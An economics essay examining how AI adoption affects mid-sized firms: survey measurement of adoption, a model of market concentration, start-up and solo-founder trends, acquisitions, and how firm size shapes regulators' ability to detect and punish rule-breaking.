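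AI use has also grown more among mid-sized firms than among the smallest. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it rose among firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

However, a larger firm is more likely to report using AI because it has more employees. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 500 chance of using AI for work. About 2% of firms with ten employees would have at least one user, compared with 33% of firms with 200, although the average employee would use AI equally often in both. Allen (2026) makes the same point in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, and adds that AI may matter less to a large firm that reports using it than to a small one. Adoption rates therefore can't show which firms gain from AI.

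### How the question changes the answer

Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose almost immediately from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The rate rose only because firms could now count AI used in marketing, accounting or personnel.

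The new wording also changed the position of mid-sized firms. Under the old question, firms with 100 to 249 employees used AI at about the same rate as smaller ones, and only those with 250 or more stood out, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The mid-sized firms' lead in the table above appeared with the broader question, perhaps because they use AI mainly in office functions that smaller firms barely have. In a separate Atlanta Fed survey of executives, firms with 100 to 249 employees were also about as likely as smaller ones to use language models. The largest firms are ahead in all the surveys, but mid-sized firms are ahead of small ones in only some.

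The question changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses then didn't know whether they used it, compared with Allen's figure of 10% to 11% for late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, but the change makes results from late October onwards harder to compare with earlier ones.

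Other methods give very different estimates. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures the share of its customers who pay for AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts firms with at least one job posting that mentions AI.

| What is counted | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
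| US workers using generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| US firms using AI, according to executives, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | July 2026 | 56% |
| US firms with an AI job posting on Indeed | Nov 2025 | 5.7% |

The first two rows come from Bonney and colleagues, the next two from Allen, and the Ramp figure from TechInformed. Weighting by employment makes a large difference because firms with 250 or more employees have 56% of all jobs. Most of the remaining differences come from who answers and what counts as use. All of these measures have gaps. Bonney and colleagues report that only about one business in ten answered the Census Bureau's AI supplement. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American companies.

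The size labels differ too. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) defines small firms as having up to 24 employees, medium-sized firms 25 to 99, and large firms 100 or more. A mid-sized firm with 300 employees would count as "large". On Ramp's index, 65.7% of large firms, 62.5% of medium-sized firms and 50.0% of small firms pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses the same data and notes that industry matters much more than size.

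Indeed Hiring Lab, which ranks firms by their number of job postings, finds a far steeper slope. In 2025, 49.9% of the top 1% of firms had an AI job posting, against 11.1% of the top third and 2.0% of the middle third. But a firm with 5,000 postings has more chances to mention AI than one with five. Since most firms are tiny, the middle third probably consists of small firms, with mid-sized ones in the top third.

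Europe's main survey covers 32 countries, leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and asks about eight specific kinds of AI. Firooz and colleagues put the EU's adoption rate at about 20% in 2025. According to the St. Louis Fed, 21% of the European firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales, so the old American question would have missed most of them. Bonin and colleagues found that the Danish firms that took up AI in 2023 were larger than those that didn't, the same pattern as in the United States.

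### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues, whose paper the San Francisco Fed published in August 2026 as an incomplete draft, ask what happens to large firms' market share as AI spreads. In their model, some firms are more productive than others and therefore larger. A firm with productivity φ adopts AI if

π_AI(φ) − Ωφ > π_no AI(φ),

where π is its profit with or without AI and Ωφ is the fixed cost. The fixed cost is higher for more productive firms, but the benefit of AI grows faster still. Every firm above a certain productivity therefore adopts, and every firm below it doesn't.

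When AI gets better or cheaper, the firms that already use it, which are the large ones, cut their costs and expand. Some smaller firms also find it worth paying the fixed cost of adopting AI, and they take customers from the large firms. Concentration rises while few firms use AI, because the first effect is stronger, and falls once many do and the second effect becomes stronger.

In a hypothetical industry, one giant sells 100, three mid-sized firms sell 30 each and six small firms sell 10 each. AI raises the sales of any firm that adopts it by 20%, and the firms adopt in order of size.

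| Firms using AI | Giant's share | Mid-sized firms' share | Small firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Giant only | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Giant and mid-sized | 41.7% | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| All | 40.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |

The giant's share rises and then falls, and different firms gain at different stages of the fall. When it drops from 44.4% to 41.7%, the mid-sized firms gain and the small ones are still losing. When it drops from 41.7% to 40%, the small firms gain at the expense of both the giant and the mid-sized firms. Falling concentration therefore doesn't by itself show that the middle is recovering.

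The fixed cost suggests that mid-sized firms adopt AI after the largest firms and before the smallest, but this is an inference, since Firooz and colleagues don't divide firms into size classes. If it is right, mid-sized firms lose ground early, regain it, and may lose some again later. Current surveys fit this order only loosely. The largest firms do lead, but about two-thirds of firms with 100 to 249 employees still report no AI use, while almost a quarter of the smallest firms already use it.

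The example also assumes that every firm survives. Firooz and colleagues compare settled states of the economy and leave out the transition between them. A mid-sized firm that closes or sells itself while its share is down can't recover later, so even a temporary rise in concentration could permanently remove some mid-sized firms.

### Has the United States passed the peak?

In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put the US rate at about 18% and conclude that concentration should fall as AI spreads further. The rate had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. That would put the country well past the model's peak.

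The forecast is fragile, though, because the 15% partly reflects how Firooz and colleagues measure concentration. They use the share of sales held by the largest 10% of firms. If the most productive firms adopt first, every adopter belongs to that group until 10% of firms use AI. Each new adopter up to that point adds to the group's share, so the peak has to come later. They also find that concentration rises and then falls when they use the top 1% instead.

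According to Allen, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the top 10% includes all mid-sized firms as well as the large ones, as in the European data. If the top 10% lose share, smaller firms gain it, and most of those have at most a few dozen employees.

The model's firms are also much more alike in size than real ones. Its AI users, the most productive 15% of firms, have 34% of all jobs, close to the 32% in the Census data. But in the real economy the largest 5% of firms have over 73% of jobs, so if firms adopted AI strictly in order of size, the first 15% would have even more. The model matches the Census figure only because it has no giant firms, so it is a weak guide to industries that have them.

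### What happened in 88 industries

Firooz and colleagues also looked for the hump in past data. They measured AI adoption by the share of online job postings that ask for AI skills, which rose from 0.48% in 2010 to 2.56% in 2025. For each narrow industry, they compared the growth in that share with the change in concentration and in markups among listed companies. They controlled for the industry's broad sector and its initial sales, employment and wages.

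The table shows how much more each outcome changed in an industry whose AI share rose by one standard deviation more than average.

| Outcome | 2010–2018 (88 industries) | 2019–2025 (86 industries) |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| Logarithm of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +0.26 | +0.006 |
| Logarithm of the markup | +0.052 | +0.042 |

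A rise of 0.26 in the logarithm raises the index by about 30%, for example from 0.20 to 0.26. So industries that took up AI faster became clearly more concentrated in the earlier period, but the link nearly disappeared in the later one. The new estimate for the top firm's share has a standard error of 1.3 points, so an effect as large as the old one is very unlikely.

The earlier result matches a finding by Babina and colleagues (2024), who studied listed companies from 2010 to 2018 and measured AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills rather than by job postings. Large firms were more likely to invest in AI, the growth that came with it occurred mainly among them, and industries that invested more became more concentrated.

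A firm that is already growing may have more money for AI, so Babina and colleagues compared firms by the universities they recruited from in 2010. The 5% of universities with the most AI researchers before 2010 would later supply the most AI graduates. Firms that already had hiring links to them found AI staff more easily during the AI boom, for reasons unrelated to the firms' later success. Acharya, Shao and Xu reuse the method in *AI and Productivity* and explain that it must also control for links to the ten top-ranked universities, because a firm that recruits good graduates of every kind might grow anyway.

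The break after 2018 is consistent with the hump, but also with other explanations. Job postings are a reasonable sign of AI use when using AI means hiring engineers, but a poor one when it means paying $20 a month for a chatbot. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 1% of firms accounted for almost 90% of AI postings in 2025, so the measure mostly tracks the hiring plans of the biggest companies. As cheap subscriptions spread, postings would become a worse guide to which industries use AI, and their link with concentration could fade for that reason alone.

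The figures also cover only listed companies. Most mid-sized firms are private, so the regressions can't show whether the middle lost or gained in either period. Firooz and colleagues note that the results are correlations, and the later period includes the pandemic, which changed market shares for many reasons other than AI.

Some evidence from elsewhere doesn't point to a fading advantage. Firooz and colleagues cite Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024), who linked AI adoption in China to rising concentration. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that large firms are more likely to use AI pricing software, and that those that do grow faster and charge higher markups.

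### Why markups kept rising

Industries that adopted AI faster also had larger increases in markups in both periods, though the link is statistically weaker in the first. So even if large firms stopped gaining share, they did not become less profitable.

In the model, this happens because a larger firm's customers are less ready to leave over price, so it can charge a higher markup over its cost. With the values that Firooz and colleagues use, a firm of average output charges about 16% above the cost of one more unit, a firm ten times that size about 32%, and a firm a tenth of that size about 9%. When AI itself gets cheaper, the firms that use it grow and pass on only part of their savings, so the average markup keeps rising however far AI spreads. When the fixed cost of adoption falls instead, the average markup eventually declines, because smaller firms with low markups gain customers.

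Because markups kept rising, Firooz and colleagues think AI progress came mostly from cheaper AI rather than a lower fixed cost of adoption. A mid-sized firm would have preferred a lower fixed cost, which helps firms that have yet to adopt AI, whereas cheaper AI helps those already using it.

### Cheaper computing and better models

The effect of AI on large firms may also depend on what kind of progress comes next. Firooz and colleagues describe a study by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) that compares two advances. Cheap rented computing, which arrived with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, helped large firms with a lot of data, and industries became more concentrated. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made it much easier to get value from raw data such as text. It helped smaller firms that had used little AI, and concentration fell.

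The two advances favour different firms because they remove different obstacles. For example, when computing gets cheaper, a retailer with ten years of tidy sales records can analyse more of them, but a rival with 300 employees that keeps its knowledge in emails and scanned invoices still has nothing it can analyse. When models learn to read emails and invoices, the rival can use what it has, and the retailer gains less because its records were already in order.

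Owning more data still gives firms an advantage. The main version of the model by Firooz and colleagues assumes that firms don't improve AI with their own data, partly because many still worry about privacy and trade secrets. In a second version, firms that produce more have more data and so get better results from AI. This helps large firms, but concentration still rises and then falls as AI spreads.

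### Who has gained so far

Most firms that use AI report little change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three.

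Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau also asked firms how AI had affected their total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% said it hadn't changed. The answers were similar across firm sizes, so they give no sign that AI is already squeezing mid-sized firms.

However, firms' reports can miss gradual changes, because a manager may not link AI to a job that was never advertised. At the Danish firms whose hiring slowed, Bonin and colleagues found that employment was 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7% below in other occupations. On average, smaller adopters fell behind but mid-sized ones didn't.

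Bonney and colleagues report that firms that use AI more widely also do better, but successful firms may simply have more money and time for it. Among firms that use AI, 57% apply it in three or fewer functions. In *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom*, David, de Souza and Schommer (2026) found that firms with AI patents grow faster than firms with other patents, but they saw no effect yet on the whole economy.

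Acharya and colleagues have better evidence on size, because they know when each firm installed AI products. They followed 2,600 listed American companies from 2011 to 2021 and compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that hadn't yet. Adopters later filed more patents, and their productivity rose by about 9% relative to the others, partly because the others' productivity fell. The gains in patenting were no stronger for larger firms, but they were generally stronger for firms that concentrate on a few lines of business, perhaps because such firms have more consistent data and know their field better.

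This is encouraging for mid-sized specialists, with two reservations. All the firms in the study were listed, had at least $10 million in assets and held a patent, and few companies with 200 employees fit that description. The study period also ended before ChatGPT, when adopting AI still meant a major project. But if size gave no extra benefit then, when the fixed costs were higher, there seems little reason to assume that the gains from AI will go to the largest firms now.

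The largest recorded gains went to firms much smaller than mid-sized ones. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into its sellers' shop-management software in 2024. They compared changes in sales between sellers that used the AI and similar ones that didn't, focusing on firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Using the AI raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders, and the smallest firms had the largest percentage gains. The market as a whole also grew, so the added sales did not all come from sellers without AI.

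Here the platform had paid the fixed cost. It developed the AI centrally, trained it on data from all its sellers and gave every shop the finished tools, so a two-person shop could adopt AI as early as larger firms, which the fixed cost would otherwise have prevented. A seller with 300 employees used to have an advantage over a tiny one because it could afford people to write product descriptions, update listings and answer customers. When a platform gives every seller tools for this work, the mid-sized seller loses that advantage, while the platform gains data from all of them.

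## How firms grow into the middle, stay small or are bought

A mid-sized seller that loses its advantage to a two-person shop may shrink below 100 employees, close, or sell itself to a larger company. Other firms grow past 100 employees and take its place. The middle keeps its size only while firms enter it as fast as they leave, and AI could change the rate at which firms grow, shrink, close or are bought.

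### Firms that move up and down

Between 1992 and 2017, 38,547 more American firms grew past 99 employees than fell back below 100, according to Press. Over the same period, a net 7,195 firms grew past the 500-employee line, so changes in size added about 31,350 firms to the middle. That is about 1,250 a year in a band of roughly 90,000. Because these are net figures, many more firms must cross these lines each year. If 5,000 firms grew past 99 employees and 3,500 dropped back, for example, the net figure would be only 1,500.

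Over those 25 years, 3,987 firms with 500 or more employees closed and 2,910 firms started at that size, so the number of large firms would have fallen if smaller ones hadn't grown.

Firm growth in the US had slowed long before generative AI. *Firm Growth and Stagnation in the United States* uses Census records to track "high-growth" firms, whose staff grows by at least about 130% in a year, for example from 45 to 105. These firms fell from 3.8% of employers in 1978 to 2.0% in 2021, while firms with almost no change in staff rose from 28% to 37%. Many of the high-growth firms are probably tiny, since a firm that grows from one employee to three also qualifies.

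Fast but less extreme growth matters more for reaching the middle, and it slowed too. A firm at the 90th percentile of growth, with firms weighted by employment, added about 42% to its staff each year in the late 1980s and about 26% in the 2010s. A firm with 20 employees would reach 100 in under five years at the earlier rate and in seven at the later one. Firms near the bottom of the growth ranking also shrank more slowly than before. When firms grow and shrink more slowly, the middle can keep its size while fewer firms pass through it.

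### Two waves of new businesses

Americans filed 5.7 million applications to start a business in 2025, the most in two decades of records, according to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The small business boom* (2026). But an application is only a request for a tax number, and few applicants ever hire anyone. *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports 501,609 applications in October 2026. The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of those applicants, about one in eighteen, to become employers within a year.

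Solo business filings have more than doubled since 2019, while filings by businesses that plan to pay wages are below their 2019 level (Wink, 2026, *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*). Full-time business owners have stayed at about 6.1% of working Americans. Wink gives the example of a home health aide who files for a tax number to see private clients at weekends. She counts as a new business, although her main job hasn't changed and she has no plans to hire.

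Retail Insider's *U.S. Business Applications Most Likely to Hire Reach 1.72 Million* (2026) is more encouraging. Based on an analysis by a company that sells digital signs to shops, it reports that "high-propensity" applications, those the Census Bureau considers most likely to lead to hiring, are 31% above their 2019 level. The two findings are compatible because an application can enter this group for reasons other than planned wages. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) lists 149,714 high-propensity applications for that month, but only 35,695 with planned wages. The Bureau also bases its expectations on how past applicants behaved, so they will be too high if AI lets today's founders manage with fewer employees.

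AI can't explain the first part of the boom in new businesses. Decker and Haltiwanger (2024), in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, date its start to the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They show that it produced employers as well as side jobs. In the year to March 2022, new firms appeared at a pace not seen since before the Great Recession. Business applications cooled from the autumn of 2023.

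AI is a more plausible cause of the second wave. Business applications picked up again in late 2024, according to Stripe Economics' *The Age of the Solopreneur*. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that one-person applications have risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from likely employers have stayed largely flat. Nearly half of the solo growth came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology and finance, but more than half came from other industries.

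### Smaller start-ups, but more of them

The best evidence on what AI itself has added comes from *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026), which ranked industries by how much of their work people do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, then compared the top half with the bottom half before and after generative AI spread in 2022. The number of new firms grew by over 20% more in the top half. All of that increase came from firms that started smaller than was typical for their industry, and the number of larger entrants didn't change. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which covers 12.8 million new firms in China, also found that the increase after ChatGPT came entirely from small firms.

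Bena and colleagues found that, among start-ups listed in the database Crunchbase, those in exposed fields had nearly 25% fewer employees at the end of their first year. Yet total employment at firms up to a year old rose by about 7% more in exposed industries than in others. The 25% figure covers the kind of start-up that seeks investors, while the 7% figure comes from government records of all young firms. If all new firms had 25% fewer staff, a 20% increase in their number would have meant 10% fewer jobs. The government figure is the better guide to the economy, and it suggests that AI has so far added small firms without reducing total hiring by new ones.

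Using 2020 to 2022 as the "before" period weakens the comparison. Decker and Haltiwanger found that after the pandemic, new business formation stayed strong in high technology but fell back in transport, construction and retail for reasons unrelated to AI. That alone would widen the gap between exposed and unexposed industries. Bena and colleagues report no such gap opening before late 2022, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

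These start-ups can hardly have affected the middle yet. The average one in the Crunchbase sample had 4.6 employees, and at 26% growth a year it would need about 13 years to reach 100. New firms took similarly long to grow in the computing era. Esposito and Zhang (2026) calculate in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that firms that first hired in 1978 or later took until 1998 to reach 42% of American payroll jobs.

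### Growing without hiring

If AI lets firms raise sales without adding staff, fewer of them will reach 100 employees. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. It measured each firm's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks, just before ChatGPT came out, that AI could do. A firm whose tasks were all exposed would have cut its staff by 8%, mostly in junior jobs. The average start-up had 31% of its tasks exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. The more exposed firms were also about 20% more likely than before to reach the top quarter for sales per employee.

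Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology industries, and again when they left out California and New York, so the slump in technology hiring after interest rates rose is less likely to explain their findings. They also found that exposed markets had 6% more new start-ups but that the average start-up was 4% smaller, so total employment barely changed.

Other data also show smaller teams at young companies. In industries that use AI, firms founded in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees after a year than similar firms founded in 2023, according to Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, which uses the company's payroll data. Kim and Koning (2026) found in *AI-Native Firms* that venture-backed companies built around AI were 25% smaller than other start-ups of the same age and industry, though investors valued them about as highly. That implies a third more value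 per employee, but valuations reflect expected future profits rather than sales.

If every firm did the same work with a quarter fewer people, mid-sized firms' share of jobs would hardly change. Under the 1/*x* rule for firm sizes, the number of firms with 100 to 499 employees would fall by a quarter, but so would the number of larger firms. AI would reduce that share only if it slowed hiring more at firms growing towards 100 employees than at firms already above that size. The Danish central bank's study found this pattern, since only adopters with fewer than 100 staff fell behind. The American studies of start-ups include too few mid-sized firms to test for it.

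### Solo founders and famous cases

*Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that solo founders started 63% of the C corporations (the usual legal form for American companies that want investors) set up through Stripe's incorporation service early in the second quarter of 2026. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) puts the share at about 36% for companies founded in 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Carta, whose software tracks who owns shares in a company, tends to record companies once they start raising money, while Stripe records them on the day they incorporate. Among the start-ups that closed a funding round on Carta in 2025, teams of two founders were the most common.

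Carey reports that the median solo start-up's revenue in its first six months fell by 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19%, so the ratio between them grew by more than half. The median may have fallen only because more people are trying. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports a similar split. New ventures rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of solo founders, but teams still dominated the highest ranks.

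Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described a betting pool among technology executives on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company will appear. Such a company would be little evidence about mid-sized firms, because one extreme case doesn't show how many firms are following it. "Billion-dollar" in these stories usually refers to what investors think a company is worth.

Revenue figures also need checking. Start-ups often report annual recurring revenue, which is the latest month's subscriptions multiplied by twelve. A company that sold $1 million of subscriptions in December can report $12 million a year even if it took in only $3 million that year, and some of those customers may cancel in January. The figure also doesn't subtract what the company pays its suppliers. Walker (2026) observes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that fast-growing AI companies spend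 at least as much as before, because money that used to go on payroll now goes on AI usage. Bena and colleagues estimate that about 95% of start-ups selling AI products rely substantially on outside AI services.

### Suppliers whose customers do the work themselves

A mid-sized supplier can also shrink because its customers stop buying. Software contractors, marketing agencies, accountants and law firms look vulnerable, since they sell office work that AI can increasingly do.

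The clearest sign so far is in computer systems design, the industry that writes software and runs IT for other companies. Esposito and Zhang show that its payroll has fallen since a peak in late 2022. But a contractor can cut jobs without losing customers if it needs fewer programmers to write the same software. The fall also began as interest rates rose and technology companies reversed their pandemic hiring. Jobs data can't show whether customers left, though sales figures could.

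Across 72 industries, Esposito and Zhang found no clear link between exposure to AI and job losses at existing workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries with one standard deviation more exposure lost 1.1 percentage points more of their jobs, with a standard error of 1.9, so the true difference could easily be zero. They add that a slow effect would also produce this result. In their model, AI that spreads over seven years lowers total paid hours by only 0.23% at the worst point, too little to see in payroll data.

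The evidence on marketing and accounting is indirect. Bena and colleagues searched public sources for how start-ups use AI internally, and found that engineering, marketing and operations ranked highest and finance and accounting lowest. A founder who writes her own advertisements with AI may never hire an agency, though many such founders couldn't have afforded one anyway. However, a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, cited by Esposito and Zhang, found that clients still pay people for tasks that AI could do. Both companies have an interest in that result. Neither finding covers law firms separately.

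Large firms were also gaining share in these trades before generative AI. According to Press, firms with fewer than 500 employees went from 60.4% of receipts in 2002 to 54.4% in 2017, a fall of about 0.4 points a year, in professional, scientific and technical services, which include law, accounting, advertising and computer systems design. If customers are now replacing these suppliers with AI, the smaller firms' share should fall faster, or the sector's total receipts should weaken.

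### When a larger company buys the firm

The official figures on firms changing size don't show acquisitions separately. Press points out that in the Census records behind them, an acquired firm stops being a separate firm but isn't treated as closed, which lowers the net number that appear to have grown. The middle's gain of 31,350 firms is therefore what remained after larger companies had bought some mid-sized firms. The gain would be the same whether 40,000 firms had grown into the middle and buyers had taken 8,650, or 31,350 had grown into it and buyers had taken none. The high-growth figures exclude growth through acquisitions.

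Comparing two sets of official statistics could help distinguish purchases of mid-sized firms from failures. Suppose a private-equity fund, which buys companies with investors' money and often a lot of debt, acquires twelve plumbing businesses with 200 employees each and runs them together. The Census Bureau groups workplaces by who controls them, so it would count one firm with 2,400 employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics identifies firms by tax number, as Decker and Haltiwanger explain, so it would still count twelve mid-sized firms if each kept its own number. If the middle shrank in the Census count but not in the Bureau of Labor Statistics count, purchases would be a more likely cause than failures. The test isn't perfect, because a buyer may move everyone onto one payroll, and companies also change tax numbers for other reasons.

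AI could give buyers a reason to acquire firms, because a single owner can spread a fixed cost across them. Ten firms with $40 million in sales each might all need a $300,000 project to start using AI. An owner of all ten who paid for the project once would save $2.7 million, or 0.7% of their combined sales, which is a weak reason to buy them. If the project cost $5 million, the saving would be $45 million, or 11% of sales, a much stronger reason. AI should therefore encourage takeovers mainly where firms need expensive custom systems, and much less where they can rent what they need.

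Firms are also bought and sold for reasons unrelated to AI. Funds that borrow to buy companies are more active when interest rates are low, and a 68-year-old owner with no successor may sell to retire. Interest rates and retirement affect every industry, so a rise in purchases of mid-sized firms would be weak evidence about AI's effect unless the rise were larger in industries more exposed to AI.

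### Where hollowing out would show first

If AI leads growing firms to stay below 100 employees, their hiring should weaken years before the number of mid-sized firms falls. Monthly and quarterly figures would show this first, although none tracks exactly the firms about to become mid-sized.

| Series | How often | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications with planned wages | Monthly | 35,695 in June 2026; such filings are below their 2019 level |
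| Employer start-ups expected within a year | Monthly | 27,867 from October 2026 applicants |
| Jobs by firm size | Quarterly | Firms with under 250 staff lost 294,000 jobs in the first three quarters of 2025, while larger firms gained 36,000 |
| Jobs by industry's exposure to AI | Quarterly | No clear link up to the first quarter of 2026 |
| Net number of firms growing past 99 staff | Yearly, after a long delay | About 1,540 a year from 1992 to 2017 |
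| Receipts by firm size | Every five years | Mid-sized firms' share level from 1963 to 2017 |

The yearly Census figures on firms crossing the 100-employee line would be the most direct evidence, but they are published late. When Decker and Haltiwanger wrote in September 2024, the newest figures ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The job losses at smaller firms in 2025 are the most worrying figures in the table. If AI were the main cause, industries more exposed to it should have lost more jobs, and so far they haven't. Causes that affect exposed and unexposed industries alike, such as weak demand or high interest rates, fit the pattern better. Tariffs may also have contributed, especially at small wholesalers and manufacturers that depend on imports. In Gusto's *2026 New Business Formation* (2026), new businesses that didn't plan to hire over the next year also most often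 blamed soft demand and costs, while productivity gains from AI ranked low among their reasons.

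## How firm size affects what regulators can see and enforce

If AI reduces the number of mid-sized firms, regulators will have more tiny firms to supervise, and huge firms will do more of the business. A regulator has to find each firm, get information from it, judge whether it has broken a rule, and impose a penalty larger than its gain from breaking the rule. Tiny firms are hard to find and punish. Huge firms are easy to find but hard to judge and sometimes hard to punish. A firm with 300 employees is easier to regulate at every step because it has an address, records that an inspector can read in a week, and enough money to pay a fine but not to fight one for ten years.

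### When breaking a rule pays

A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule when

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that the regulator inspects the firm and catches it, *F* is the fine, *A* is what the firm owns, and *g* is what it gains by breaking the rule. The formula uses the smaller of the fine and the assets because nobody can collect $10 million from a firm that owns $50,000. With invented numbers:

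| | Mid-sized firm | Micro-firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Fine | $10 million | $10 million |
| Assets | $20 million | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $500,000 | $50 |

The mid-sized firm will follow any rule that costs it less than $500,000, but the micro-firm will follow a rule only if it costs less than $50. Doubling the fine doubles the mid-sized firm's expected loss but doesn't change the micro-firm's, because the micro-firm already stands to lose everything it has.

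More inspections would help, but there are far too many tiny firms. Inspecting 5% of America's roughly 90,000 mid-sized firms takes 4,500 visits a year. Inspecting one in a thousand of its 30.4 million businesses without employees takes about 30,000, and raising the micro-firm's expected loss to a still modest $5,000 would take about 3 million. At the one-in-a-thousand rate, if sixty five-person firms replaced one firm of 300, their combined expected loss would be $3,000 instead of $500,000.

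The formula leaves out that many owners obey the law because it is the law, or because they fear losing a licence or going to prison. It also leaves out that regulators follow up complaints instead of choosing firms at random. These factors matter less when customers don't know who harmed them, or when the owner can close the firm and quickly open another.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish wrongdoers who can't be found from those who can't pay, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A public register of firms that use AI for risky purposes would make wrongdoers easier to find but no more able to pay.

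### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court awards "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a firm with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes it liable for $30,000. It will therefore take on activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full, and take too little care while doing them.

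For example, suppose a small firm runs an AI agent that pays its customers' bills, and a serious mistake would cost those customers $1 million. Testing costs $8,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of such a mistake from 2% to 1%. Testing is worthwhile, since it prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year. But a firm with $50,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so testing reduces its own expected loss by just $500, and it skips the tests. Only firms with more than $800,000 in assets would pay for them.

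That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so testing removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay, and any firm with more than $400,000 in assets will test. Shavell proves more generally that the problem is milder under negligence, although firms with very few assets take too little care under either rule.

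Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because poor firms have little reason to buy it. If the firm with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium pays for losses it would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve firms' decisions but may also keep out low-asset firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance also works well only if insurers can see how careful a firm is. Otherwise, the firm has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. An insurer could probably check whether a firm tests its agents and keeps logs, but not whether anyone reads the logs.

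If insurers can check the firms they cover, the regulator's task becomes much smaller, because 10,000 tiny firms might buy cover from twenty insurers. The insurers would do much of the inspecting, with their own money at stake.

Large firms can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on its assets relative to the harm it could do, and AI may lower that ratio for small firms. A company with eight employees and 300 AI agents can make mistakes on a scale that used to require a few hundred staff, while owning no more than an eight-person company did before.

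### What the largest firms can do

A regulator can inspect a very large firm every day of the year and still not understand what it finds. The firm holds the logs and test results, employs most of the people who can interpret them, and can hire away the regulator's best staff at several times their salary.

A large firm can also afford a long court case. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates that it thought were shutting out a rival. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022. The Commission then imposed a new fine of €376 million for the part of the conduct that the court hadn't cleared, and in 2024 the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of the original fine. Intel won because the judges found faults in the Commission's analysis, so long court cases can also protect firms from regulators' mistakes. But few companies with 300 employees could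 have paid lawyers for the fifteen years this took.

A fine deters less when it is delayed or uncertain. Suppose a regulator is certain to catch a giant company but has only an even chance of winning in court, and the $1 billion fine would arrive after ten years. At an interest rate of 8%, the expected fine is worth about $230 million today, so a practice that earns the company $250 million is worth the risk.

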